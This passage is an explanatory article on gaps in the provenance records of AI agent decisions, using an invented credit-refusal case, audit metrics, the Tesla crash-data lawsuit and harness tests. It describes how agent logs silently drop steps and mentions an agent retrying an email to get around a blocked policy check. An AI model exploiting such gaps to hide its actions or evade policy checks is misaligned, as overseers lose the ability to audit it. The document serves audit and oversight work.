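# Missing steps in the records of AI decisions: how provenance gaps are detected and used in audit

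## What is the provenance chain of a machine-made decision?

A provenance chain is the set of linked records that connects the inputs and authority behind a decision to its outcome. Auditors use these chains to establish which data went into a decision, which software processed them, which rules applied and who approved the result. Provenance records are older than AI. Scientists keep them so that others can repeat a computation, and manufacturers keep them to trace materials through a supply chain. When software makes or carries out a decision, there may be no witness who can describe what happened, which leaves an auditor with little besides the records.

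An event is something that happens during a decision, such as a tool call, a model output, a check or an approval. A record is a stored report that an event happened. An event can occur without a record. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and calls other software, known as tools, to carry it out. In systems built on agents, the records usually come from the harness, the software that runs the agent, makes the tool calls for it and writes the log.

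A provenance gap is a place in the chain where an event occurred, or should have occurred, and no usable record of it exists. An incomplete record can therefore leave a gap. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls a database while the log notes only that a call took place. Without the query or the data that came back, nobody can reconstruct from the log what the agent asked for or received.

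### An invented example: one refused credit application

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to handle credit applications. One application passes through eight events, from its arrival to the refusal letter. Each event's record has its own identifier and that of its parent, the record of the event that led directly to this one. Each record also carries the application number, A-2041, as a correlation identifier, a value that all records of one decision share so that an auditor can join them across systems.

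| Event | What happened | Who or what acted | Record | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application received | Lender's web form | R1 | none |
| 2 | Credit bureau queried | AI agent | R2 | R1 |
| 3 | Bureau replies | Credit bureau | R3 | R2 |
| 4 | Model scores the application | Scoring model | R4 | R3 |
| 5 | Policy check asks for human review | Policy check | R5 | R4 |
| 6 | Reviewer decides | Human reviewer | **missing** | – |
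| 7 | Refusal issued | AI agent | R7 | R6 |
| 8 | Letter sent | Mail system | R8 | R7 |

The reviewer made a decision, but no record of it exists. The harness reserved the identifier R6 when the policy check asked for a review, and the refusal, R7, lists R6 as its parent, so that link points to a missing record. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell that a person made a decision, because the same seven records could exist if nobody had looked at the application.

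Real chains often branch, although the single column of parents makes this one look like a line. The score in event 4 depended on the application form as well as the bureau's reply, so a fuller chain would link it to both.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if its records have not changed since they were written, and it is complete if every event of the relevant kind has a record. The lender's log can have integrity without being complete. A cryptographic check, for instance on a hash chain (a log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it), could confirm that the seven surviving records are exactly as the harness wrote them, even though the reviewer's decision is missing.

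Nian and colleagues measure integrity and coverage separately in their framework for auditing AI agents. They grade integrity on four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a hash-chained log and a digitally signed one. Coverage is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. If all eight events in the credit case count as relevant, coverage is seven eighths, or 87.5 percent, whatever the log's level of integrity. They still regard integrity as the foundation for the rest, because a full set of records is of little use if anyone could have rewritten them.

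An auditor can test integrity from the records alone if those records have the right cryptographic protection. The other measure, seven eighths in this example, also requires knowing how many events occurred. We know there were eight only because the example is invented. In a real audit, an auditor would have seven log entries and no count of the events behind them. Nian and colleagues have the same problem with their measure for whole phases of a run, such as a retry or an approval, because it does not by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, and they consider the problem open.

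### Entities, activities and agents

The standard vocabulary for provenance comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general data model, PROV, with three core types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or a printed book. An activity occurs over time and acts on or with entities, for example by using, changing or producing them. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. "Agent" here is broader than "AI agent" and includes people, companies and running programs.

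Seven relations connect the three types. Their names are in the past tense because provenance describes what happened, as opposed to what may happen.

| PROV relation | What it connects | In the credit case |
|---|---|---|
| used | activity to entity | Scoring used the bureau's reply |
| wasGeneratedBy | entity to activity | The score came out of the scoring |
| wasInformedBy | activity to activity | The policy check took in something the scoring produced |
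| wasDerivedFrom | entity to entity | The letter came from the refusal |
| wasAttributedTo | entity to agent | The review decision belongs to the reviewer |
| wasAssociatedWith | activity to agent | The reviewer had a role in the review |
| actedOnBehalfOf | agent to agent | The reviewer acted for the lender |

In this vocabulary, losing one record removes several things from the graph. The review was an activity that generated an entity, the reviewer's decision, and two relations tied the review and the decision to a named person. Without R6, the refusal rests on a decision with no recorded activity that produced it and no link to the person who made it. The lender remains in the graph, and under PROV's notion of delegation, a party that lets another act for it retains some responsibility for the outcome.

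In PROV, an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint. Similarly, a record that credit-scoring software received an applicant's postcode does not establish that the postcode affected the score.

The model also lets whoever applies it choose the level of detail. A derivation can be recorded as a link between two entities, and naming the activity, usage and generation behind it is optional. The lender could therefore state in valid PROV that the letter derived from the application, without mentioning any step in between. Conforming to the standard is thus weak evidence that a record is complete. PROV does include the plan, an entity that represents the steps an agent intended to take. An auditor who has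 the plan can compare the recorded execution with it.

PROV predates language-model agents and has no types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. Its AIAgent is a subtype of the PROV agent. Each run of a tool is an activity called AgentTool, and each call to a model is an activity called AIModelInvocation, which uses a Prompt and an AIModel and generates a ResponseData entity. A wasInformedBy relation links the tool run to the model calls it relied on. If the lender's agent used a language model to word the refusal, event 7 would become a small graph instead of one row in the table, with separate nodes for the prompt, the response and the model's settings.

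To capture all this, a programmer marks each tool function with a short label, and the provenance software logs the function's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the language model logs prompts and responses. Souza and colleagues demonstrate the method on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every printed layer, sensor data feed a physics model, an evaluation step scores the possible control settings, and an AI agent picks one with the help of a language model. The choice for one layer is an input to the choice for the next, and a print can have thousands of layers.

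The graph supports five sample queries, including the complete lineage of a decision back to the first sensor reading, the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and the spread of an error through later layers. Each query follows links from node to node, so it can go back only as far as the links do. The evaluation shows that the queries work where capture has succeeded, but it does not measure how often capture misses something. Souza and colleagues also do not describe a class specific to human approval. A lender could record event 6 as an ordinary activity associated with a person, but someone would have to decide to do so.

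### Traces and spans

Most software firms that log their AI agents use tools that grew out of web service monitoring, and these tools use a simpler structure. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for such monitoring, builds on the span, which represents one unit of work. A span has a name, start and end times, a status, an identifier, and the identifier of the trace it belongs to. Every span except the first in a trace, called the root span, also has the identifier of its parent span. Programs pass the identifiers along when they call one another, so monitoring software can assemble spans from different machines into one trace.

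OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a graph whose links have a direction and never loop back. The links are parent-child relations between spans. The *Overview* also says that the spans define the trace implicitly. No separate list shows which spans a trace should contain, so a trace with a span missing still counts as a trace.

The project has drawn up naming conventions for AI systems so that different products log the same operation in the same way. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a span for the execution of a tool. In the credit case, events 2 and 3 would fit into one such span, with the query as the tool's arguments and the bureau's reply as its result. Both fields are optional, and an operator has to switch them on. The tool's name is only "recommended". The conventions also advise against capturing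 model instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, because such content is often large and sensitive and may fall under privacy rules. Operators can store it on the span, or elsewhere under separate access controls and keep a reference. With the default settings, the lender's trace would show when the agent called the bureau and that the call succeeded, but not which applicant the query concerned or what the bureau answered. Under the definition above, that missing information can already be a gap.

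Human decisions are less well covered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list eight predefined operations: chat, text completion, content generation, embeddings, retrieval, tool execution, agent creation and agent invocation. None of them is an approval or a review. Developers may add operations with their own names, so event 6 could have a span, but an auditor could not expect two lenders to give it the same name. The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of 21 August.

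A parent link is also weaker than PROV's "used". It places a step within the structure of the run, and Nian and colleagues point out that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. Agent logs have the same weakness. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENTTRAILS* that these logs are typically chronological and rarely hold explicit dependencies. A tool call may reuse a file from many steps earlier, and two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. *AGENTTRAILS* reports 234 dependencies in ten hand-annotated agent traces, about 23 per trace.

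### How far the chain reaches

The eight events begin with an application and end with a letter, but those limits are a choice. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) argues for much wider ones. It defines the term as the use of provenance methods to expose the "decision pipeline", meaning the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its knock-on effects, both when people design a system and when it runs. For the lender, this would include the data behind the scoring model, the sources the bureau used to compile its file and the consequences of the refusal.

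Their reason is mainly legal. To hold someone accountable, an investigator has to find out which person or organisation was responsible for a step and who owes an explanation for it, and this often matters more than how an algorithm works internally. This is hard in modern systems because data pass through many components and organisations. Singh and colleagues observe that visibility over data usually ends at a technical boundary between two software components or an administrative boundary between two organisations. R3 lies on an administrative boundary, so the lender can store the bureau's full reply without knowing how the bureau produced it.

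The paper argues for a research programme and does not report a working system, and it acknowledges that provenance will not solve every problem of accountability. Its wider view of provenance affects what counts as a complete log. A complete log has a record for every event *of the relevant kind*, so somebody must first decide which kinds are relevant. The lender's log lacks one record in eight if the decision starts with the application, and far more if it starts with the training of the scoring model.

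### States and reasons

A chain may record every event and still leave out why the software took each step. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) distinguishes computational state from reasoning provenance, both of which a log can hold. The computational state at step *k* is *S*ₖ = (*M*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *T*ₖ), where *M*ₖ is the message history so far, *C*ₖ is the internal values of the agent framework, and *T*ₖ is the tool calls with their arguments and results. The reasoning provenance at the same step is *R*ₖ = (*I*ₖ, *O*ₖ, *N*ₖ, *P*ₖ), where *I*ₖ is the intent behind the action, *O*ₖ is the observation the agent drew from the result, *N*ₖ is the inference about what to do next, and *P*ₖ is the version of the plan the agent was following.

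Vispute and Kadam argue that an agent's reasons cannot in general be inferred from its tool calls and saved state. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks whether a certain network service is running. In one run it does so because it plans to test every layer of the system in turn, and in another because it has spotted a telltale code in the error message. The tool call and saved state are identical in both runs. Vispute and Kadam accept that an analyst can sometimes recover reasons from the text of a model's responses, but they expect the results to be patchy and hard to compare across runs. They propose that the agent record its reasons in fixed fields as it works, and they describe broader empirical testing of the proposal as ongoing.

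The agent fills in these fields itself, which is an acknowledged weakness. A language model can produce a tidy explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its output. How much this matters for the lender depends on what kind of software made the policy check in event 5. If the check is an ordinary rule in code, the reason for the referral is the rule together with the value that triggered it, and R5 can record both exactly. If a language model made the check and wrote "referred because the stated income looks inconsistent", R5 is good evidence that the model produced that sentence but much weaker evidence that the income figure led to the referral.

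## Why does one missing step matter for accountability?

The lender has seven sound records out of eight for application A-2041, yet it cannot show that anybody reviewed the case before the refusal went out. Nian and colleagues define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sets a broader standard, under which people should be able to trace any consequential action by an AI agent to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. The paper reviews 89 primary sources and finds few documented deployments that reliably meet all of these conditions. Losing a single record can make every one of them impossible to meet, and the damage depends more on where the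 record belongs in the chain than on how much of the log is missing.

### The contents of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a list of five items:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under audit and *c* is its context. The finding *ν* is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The responsible component, or chain of components and people, is *r*, and *σ* is the supporting records' protection against tampering. If any item is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

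Suppose the lender requires a person to review every referred case before it can be refused. For A-2041, the auditor can fill in *s* from R7, the record of the refusal, and *σ* from the log's hash chain, if it has one. The other three items depend on R6, which is missing. Without it, the auditor does not know whether a review took place between the referral and the refusal, so *c* is incomplete and the auditor cannot determine *ν*. The trail of responsibility, *r*, stops at the AI agent that issued the refusal.

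A missing step can also change how an auditor should read the surviving records. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. An auditor who sees only the two surviving entries cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a second attempt to get around the policy.

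### Measuring what is missing

The table shows five of the framework's measures of missing evidence for the credit case. The first is the coverage figure of seven eighths from the previous section.

| Measure | What it counts | Credit case without R6 |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Share of policy-relevant actions with at least one recorded field | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| Record fidelity | Average share of necessary fields that survive, over the actions that have a record | 100%, if the seven records are full |
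| Lifecycle phase coverage | Share of the run's phases that an auditor can identify from the records | 4/5 = 80% |
| Gap burden | Total size of the phases that an auditor cannot identify, in steps or in time | 1 step |
| Attribution completeness | Share of policy-relevant actions whose whole chain of responsibility survives | 5/8 = 62.5% |

A phase is an unbroken series of steps with the same label. Suppose the lender labels event 1 as intake, events 2 and 3 as data collection, events 4 and 5 as assessment, event 6 as human review, and events 7 and 8 as execution. The auditor can identify four of these five phases. The gap burden is one step, but an operator may measure it in time instead. If the reviewer had the file for two hours and everything else took a minute, the gap burden would be two hours, nearly the whole run.

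Attribution completeness requires a responsibility chain for each action, from whoever or whatever carried it out back to the party with the original authority. Suppose that party is always the lender. The chains for events 1 to 5 are intact because they do not pass through the reviewer. The chain for the refusal runs from the AI agent to the reviewer to the lender, and the chain for the letter runs from the mail system through the agent and the reviewer to the lender. Both now break at the reviewer, and the review itself has no record. Losing one of the eight records therefore leaves three of the eight actions without full attribution. If the lost record had been an approval at the start of the process, every later action that relied on it would have lost its chain too.

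Record fidelity averages only over actions that have a record. If R6 had survived with one of four necessary fields and the other records were full, fidelity would be 7.25/8, or 90.6 percent. Losing R6 raises it to 100 percent. Anyone who read this measure alone would reward the lender for deleting a poor record, so readers also need the action coverage rate. Nian and colleagues pair the two measures because a log can also record an action but omit necessary details, as with the database call whose query was missing.

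Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if every measure meets a threshold that the operator has chosen. They acknowledge that they offer no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds. If the operator required at least 80 percent for actions and phases and allowed a gap burden of at most one step, the credit case would pass those three tests, even though nobody could establish who refused the application. A strict threshold for attribution would catch the problem. Nian and colleagues also have not yet tested the full framework on any deployed system.

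### One absent field and many undecidable rules

Proposition 1 in Nian and colleagues' framework describes what happens when no record holds a field that an auditor needs. It applies to structural policies, which are rules that software can check against the records, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Each check can return comply, violate or undecidable (written ⊥).

Let *π* be a structural policy, *F* the set of fields needed to decide it, and *S* the non-empty set of steps whose records could supply those fields. If some field *f* in *F* is absent from the records of every step in *S*, then *π* is undecidable, because deciding it requires every field in *F* to appear somewhere in the combined records of *S*.

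Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, but it has large practical consequences. Losing R6 makes the review rule undecidable for one application. Suppose instead that the lender's log format records the time of each review but not the reviewer's name. The lender then cannot show for any application that the reviewer had the required training, that the reviewer was not a relative of the applicant, or that two different people reviewed a large loan. Logging another hundred thousand applications in the same format would not make any of these rules checkable.

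The proof assumes that deciding whether a rule was followed always takes every required field, which is too strong for some rules. For example, a rule might require a trained reviewer to approve each refusal before it goes out. If the record shows that the approval came a day after the refusal, the lender broke the rule, whoever the reviewer was. But to show compliance, the lender would need both the reviewer's name and the time of approval. A missing field can therefore prevent a lender that followed the rule from proving it, while leaving some violations provable.

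### A break in a chain of hand-offs

When several agents work on one task, where a gap falls largely determines how much information an auditor loses. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log includes B's call but not that A started the task, so an auditor can see what made the call but not on whose behalf.

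Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a measure for this situation called Chain Auditability Depth. Take a chain *v*₀ → *v*₁ → … → *v*ₙ, in which *v*₀ is a person or organisation and each arrow is a hand-off. The depth is the position of the first hand-off without a record:

CAD(*v*ₙ) = min{ *j* ≥ 1 : the log has no record of *v*ⱼ₋₁ → *v*ⱼ }

If every hand-off has a record, Zhou sets the depth to *n*.

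Suppose a manager, *v*₀, asks a planning agent, *v*₁, to buy some equipment. The planning agent passes the task to a research agent, *v*₂, which passes its choice to a purchasing agent, *v*₃, which instructs a payment agent, *v*₄. There are four hand-offs, and the third, from research to purchasing, has no record. The depth is 3. An auditor can follow the request from the manager as far as the research agent. The log also shows that the purchasing agent ordered a payment, but not what it had been told to buy, so the auditor cannot tell whether the payment resulted from the manager's request, even though three of the four hand-offs have records.

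Zhou adds that the gap prevents a second kind of check, in which an auditor reruns an agent's declared model on the recorded input and compares the outputs. The purchasing agent has no authenticated input, so the auditor cannot check it this way. The auditor could still rerun the payment agent, but a match would show only that the payment agent correctly processed an instruction of unknown origin.

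The definition has a flaw at the end of the chain:

| Missing hand-off | Depth under Zhou's definition | Agents whose output an auditor can trace to *v*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄ |
| First | 1 | None |
| Third | 3 | *v*₁, *v*₂ |
| Fourth | 4 | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |

A chain that lacks only its last hand-off gets the same value as a complete chain. Zhou's statement about what is lost when a record is missing doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the depth is less than *n*. This matters because the last hand-off often leads to the action with an outside effect, such as the payment here. Counting the hand-offs before the first gap is a simple fix, which gives 4 for the complete chain and 3 for the chain without its last record.

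Zhou's result also concerns a single path through a single log. An auditor might still trace the payment if the task reached the purchasing agent by another recorded route, or if someone kept a copy of the message. Zhou's log uses signatures and a hash chain to expose alterations, but its basic design assumes that the operator will not omit records.

### Was the refusal solely automated?

The credit applicant's legal rights could depend on the missing review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. One exception is explicit consent, but a lender that relies on it must still let the applicant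 obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The refusal was solely automated if nobody looked at the file, but not if the reviewer read it and made up their own mind. The log is consistent with either. The GDPR also requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows its data-protection principles, so the lender could not expect a regulator to assume that the reviewer had read the file and made up their own mind.

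Even if R6 survived, it might not settle the matter. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, require meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A record marked only "reviewed" would not establish that.

The Court of Justice of the European Union complicated the question further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

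The court held that producing such a score is itself automated decision-making under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender usually could not explain how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not have a decision-maker's duty to explain it.

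If the bureau's reply in event 3 included a score of this kind, the auditor would need to know how heavily the reviewer relied on it. The score may have been a decision in the court's sense if the reviewer followed it almost automatically, even though a person made the final choice, but it probably was not if the reviewer gave it little weight and refused the loan for other reasons. The judgment does not directly address the score in event 4, which came from the lender's own model, but the auditor would still need to know how much the reviewer contributed. A useful R6 would need to record what the reviewer looked at and why they refused the loan, as well as their name and the time.

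### Missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida included a long dispute about missing machine data. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that on 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while looking for a phone he had dropped. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

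The missing data were a "collision snapshot", which included what the car's cameras had detected before the impact. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. When the plaintiffs later asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have them.

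According to testimony from the Autopilot team, someone at Tesla had probably deleted the company's copy from the central database, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. According to Tesla's description in a 14 April document from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), its system first indexes each snapshot by the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer, then splits up the files and indexes them by a trip identifier. Staff need one of these identifiers to find the data for a particular crash. A company can therefore hold a record that it cannot or does not find, which leaves an investigator without the evidence, just as if the record did not exist.

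In June 2019 a highway patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and its media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician there copied some data and told him the data was corrupted. The patrol kept both units, and the plaintiffs recovered them in 2024. That October a hacker who specialised in Tesla's computers examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's memory. Thadani and Siddiqui report that within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

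Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) adds details from the trial transcripts. The copied memory contained the snapshot's file name, digital fingerprint and location on Tesla's server. The plaintiffs used these to demand the server's logs, and Tesla produced the file. The logs showed that Tesla had held the file since 18:16 Pacific time on the day of the crash, two minutes after the time of impact that Thadani and Siddiqui give.

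In an annotated video made for the jury from the recovered data, the car detects a parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and plans a path through the vehicle. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. According to Electrek, the data also showed that Autopilot was active, that the map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, and that there was no record of an alert telling the driver to take over. The plaintiffs' expert inferred from the missing record that the car gave no alert. That inference is reasonable only if the car would have logged an alert, and the expert had found logs showing that Tesla's systems could issue such warnings.

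Both sides thought the data helped them. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and responsible for $243 million in damages.

Electrek accuses Tesla of a deliberate cover-up. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that the company had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving them. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked that court to leave the verdict in place (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still open on 9 November 2026, when Curley reported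 Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

It is unclear how much the missing data affected the verdict. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant in its request for a new trial, but an unnamed person with knowledge of the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it had probably had a significant impact. Two vehicle-data specialists interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) focused instead on weak driver monitoring and Tesla's failure to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

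### Can outcomes be judged without the steps?

The specialists' comments point to a serious objection, which is that an investigator may be able to judge a system by its results without a full account of how it reached them. Without R6, a regulator could still compare the lender's refusals across thousands of similar applicants to look for discrimination, or check whether A-2041 met the published lending criteria. The Benavides plaintiffs were also preparing to go to trial without the snapshot before they recovered it.

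The objection is right for questions about results, where a large sample of outcomes may be better evidence of discrimination than one perfectly documented case. But many rules govern the procedure. A refusal can be correct on the applicant's finances and still violate her right to a human decision, and the letter would be identical whether or not a human made the decision. Dividing responsibility also depends on the steps. Everyone in the Florida case knew the outcome of the crash, but the jury had to divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. It mattered to that decision what the car had detected and whether it had warned the driver.

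Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from their definitions, which require the auditor to reach a finding from the record alone. But courts and regulators have other evidence. The lender could ask its staff who handled A-2041, and the reviewer might remember it or have sent an email about it. Auditors can sometimes reconstruct missing steps from other material. A gap therefore does not always end an inquiry, but it makes the result depend on evidence that nobody planned to keep. If only software took the missing step, there may be no witness to ask.

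A lender might also prefer to prevent unapproved refusals rather than record each approval. If its software cannot issue a refusal until a reviewer approves it, the refusal is itself some evidence of approval. That evidence is only as reliable as the software's control, and Nian and colleagues point out that if a person overrides such a control, the override needs its own record.

Speed is a weak reason to leave steps out of the record. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool that checks and logs an agent's tool calls before they run, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, compared with the one to thirty seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. Some of them built Aegis, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Privacy is a better reason, because a full R6 would contain a named employee's reasoning about a named applicant's finances. Nian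 and colleagues have not established which privacy techniques would protect such details while keeping the record useful to an auditor.

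## How do steps go missing from the record?

The shape of a gap, meaning which part of the chain is missing, determines what an auditor can no longer establish about the decision. Its cause determines how many other decisions have the same gap. If a crash destroyed R6, the loss may affect only application A-2041, but if the lender's software has no code for recording reviews, every referred application lacks a review record.

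| Shape | What it would look like in the credit case |
|---|---|
| Missing start | R1 is lost, and the chain begins with a bureau query that nobody seems to have requested |
| Missing middle | R6 is lost, as in the original example |
| Cut-off end | R8 is lost, and nothing shows that a letter went out |
| Missing branch | The agent also ran a fraud check alongside the bureau query, and the check left no records |
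| Missing field | R6 survives but does not name the reviewer |
| Whole run absent | No record anywhere carries the number A-2041 |

Each shape can have several causes, and each cause tends to affect a particular set of runs.

| Cause | Usual shape | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| No code records the event | Missing middle, branch or field | Every run that includes the event |
| The harness refuses or retries a step without logging it | Missing middle | Runs in which a reply or call fails |
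| A buffer overflows or a process crashes | Cut-off end, or scattered losses | Busy periods and crashed runs |
| A boundary between systems breaks the correlation identifier | Cut-off end on one side, missing start on the other | Every run that crosses the boundary |
| Sampling drops records | Whole run absent, or scattered losses | A random share |
| The retention period ends | Whole run absent, or one system's part of it | Everything older than the limit |
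| Someone deletes records | Any | Whatever that person selects |

Several of these kinds of gap occur in ordinary use. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five harnesses for coding agents on fourteen programming tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run, and compared each harness's record with a separate log kept by their test environment. Across 365 unaltered records, they found 14 cases in which the harness had not written the last message or tool call before the run timed out or crashed. In a later set of 28 runs, six records from the Cline harness held long file contents only in shortened form. One run in a smaller set left no record.

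### Events that no code records

Software records an event only if a programmer has set it up to do so. A tool that nobody has labelled for PROV-AGENT, for example, works normally but leaves no provenance. This can easily happen when a company adds a tool after setting up its logging. Steps can also go missing when part of a decision takes place outside the logged software, such as when the lender's reviewer reads the file in one program and tells a colleague the answer by phone.

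Harnesses also do work that their programmers may not think of as part of the run. Aider, another harness in Dai and colleagues' tests, sometimes asks the model to summarise a long conversation. It keeps the summary in memory, and in two runs the summary was missing from the saved record. If the model then works from the summary, an auditor cannot read the text its later replies are based on.

*Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026), a security vendor's research post, identifies three places where a company can observe a coding agent and reports that two of them describe what should happen. These two can contain an instruction to run a tool without showing that the tool ran. A company may therefore have plenty of data about an agent but no record of some of its actions.

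### Replies that the harness refuses

SWE-agent is an open-source harness that lets a language model repair software. Dai and colleagues ran it exactly as its developers released it and found that its records lacked some of the tool calls the model had made. The loss happens as follows:

1. The model sends a single reply that asks for three tool calls.
2. SWE-agent accepts only one call per turn, so it runs none of the three.
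3. It sends the model an error message that asks for a single call.
4. The model replies with one call.
5. SWE-agent runs that call and continues. Its saved record contains neither the refused reply nor the error message.

In Dai and colleagues' example run, the outside log held four messages from this exchange, but SWE-agent's record held only the last two. The record contained nothing false and no sign that two messages were missing. R6, by contrast, left a broken link, because the refusal listed it as a parent.

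SWE-agent also leaves a tool call out of the saved record when the call includes an argument it does not accept. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 9 November 2026, the model sent 412 tool calls. The saved records were missing 37 of them (9 percent), and 19 of the runs were affected. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 carried a "timeout" argument that GPT-5.5 adds and SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

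How often SWE-agent's records were incomplete or misleading depended on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 12 of 28 records lacked calls from refused replies, while four of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5 had an omission or a mislabelled entry that would mislead a reader. An operator could therefore test its logging with one model, switch to another and start losing steps from its records without changing the harness.

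These rates are weak evidence about harnesses in general. Of the 365 records, Dai and colleagues count 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 from SWE-agent and two from Aider. All the tasks were short programming jobs, so the rates could be quite different for long runs or for credit decisions.

A rejected reply can change how an auditor should judge a run, even though SWE-agent never ran the calls in it and they had no effect outside the conversation. Suppose the lender's harness worked like SWE-agent, and the agent's first reply contained calls to query the credit bureau, issue a refusal and send the letter. The harness would reject that reply, and the agent would then send the bureau query alone. In the saved record, the agent would appear to have collected the data before deciding anything, and an auditor would not learn that the model had chosen to refuse the applicant before it saw her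 credit file.

Retries cause a similar gap when software logs only the attempt that succeeded. If the bureau query timed out twice and worked on the third try, the lender's log might contain one query while the bureau received three. Unlike SWE-agent's refused calls, these failed attempts may have had outside effects, for example if the bureau records every search on the applicant.

### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

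Dai and colleagues noticed the missing calls only because they had a second log to compare with SWE-agent's. They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the five harnesses from their experiments, to see whether any keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime (the software that carries out the run). A framework qualified only if an outsider could compare its log with something the runtime did not write.

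None of the sixteen qualified. Thirteen keep no append-only log. The other three do, but the runtime writes it, and in one case also computes a checksum over it. That checksum covers only what the runtime wrote, so it would not expose a missing refused reply.

A language model read each framework's code at a fixed version and judged it three times, with the majority verdict taken as final. It had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor did the same and also found no qualifying framework. The two models agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and on the other the second model gave partial credit where the first gave none. People did not check this property. On other properties in the same audit, two human annotators agreed with the model on 26 of 33 judgements, one short of the threshold that Dai and colleagues had set in advance, and they make no claims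 about those properties. The agreement between the two models is reasonable evidence for the main result, but a human check would have made it stronger.

The sample is also limited to software with public source code, which excludes Claude Code, and four of the projects had five or fewer code changes in the preceding year. The result covers only what the frameworks provide, and a company can add its own outside log. Without one, a framework's record may well be complete, but nobody outside the company can confirm that.

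### Losses under load and in crashes

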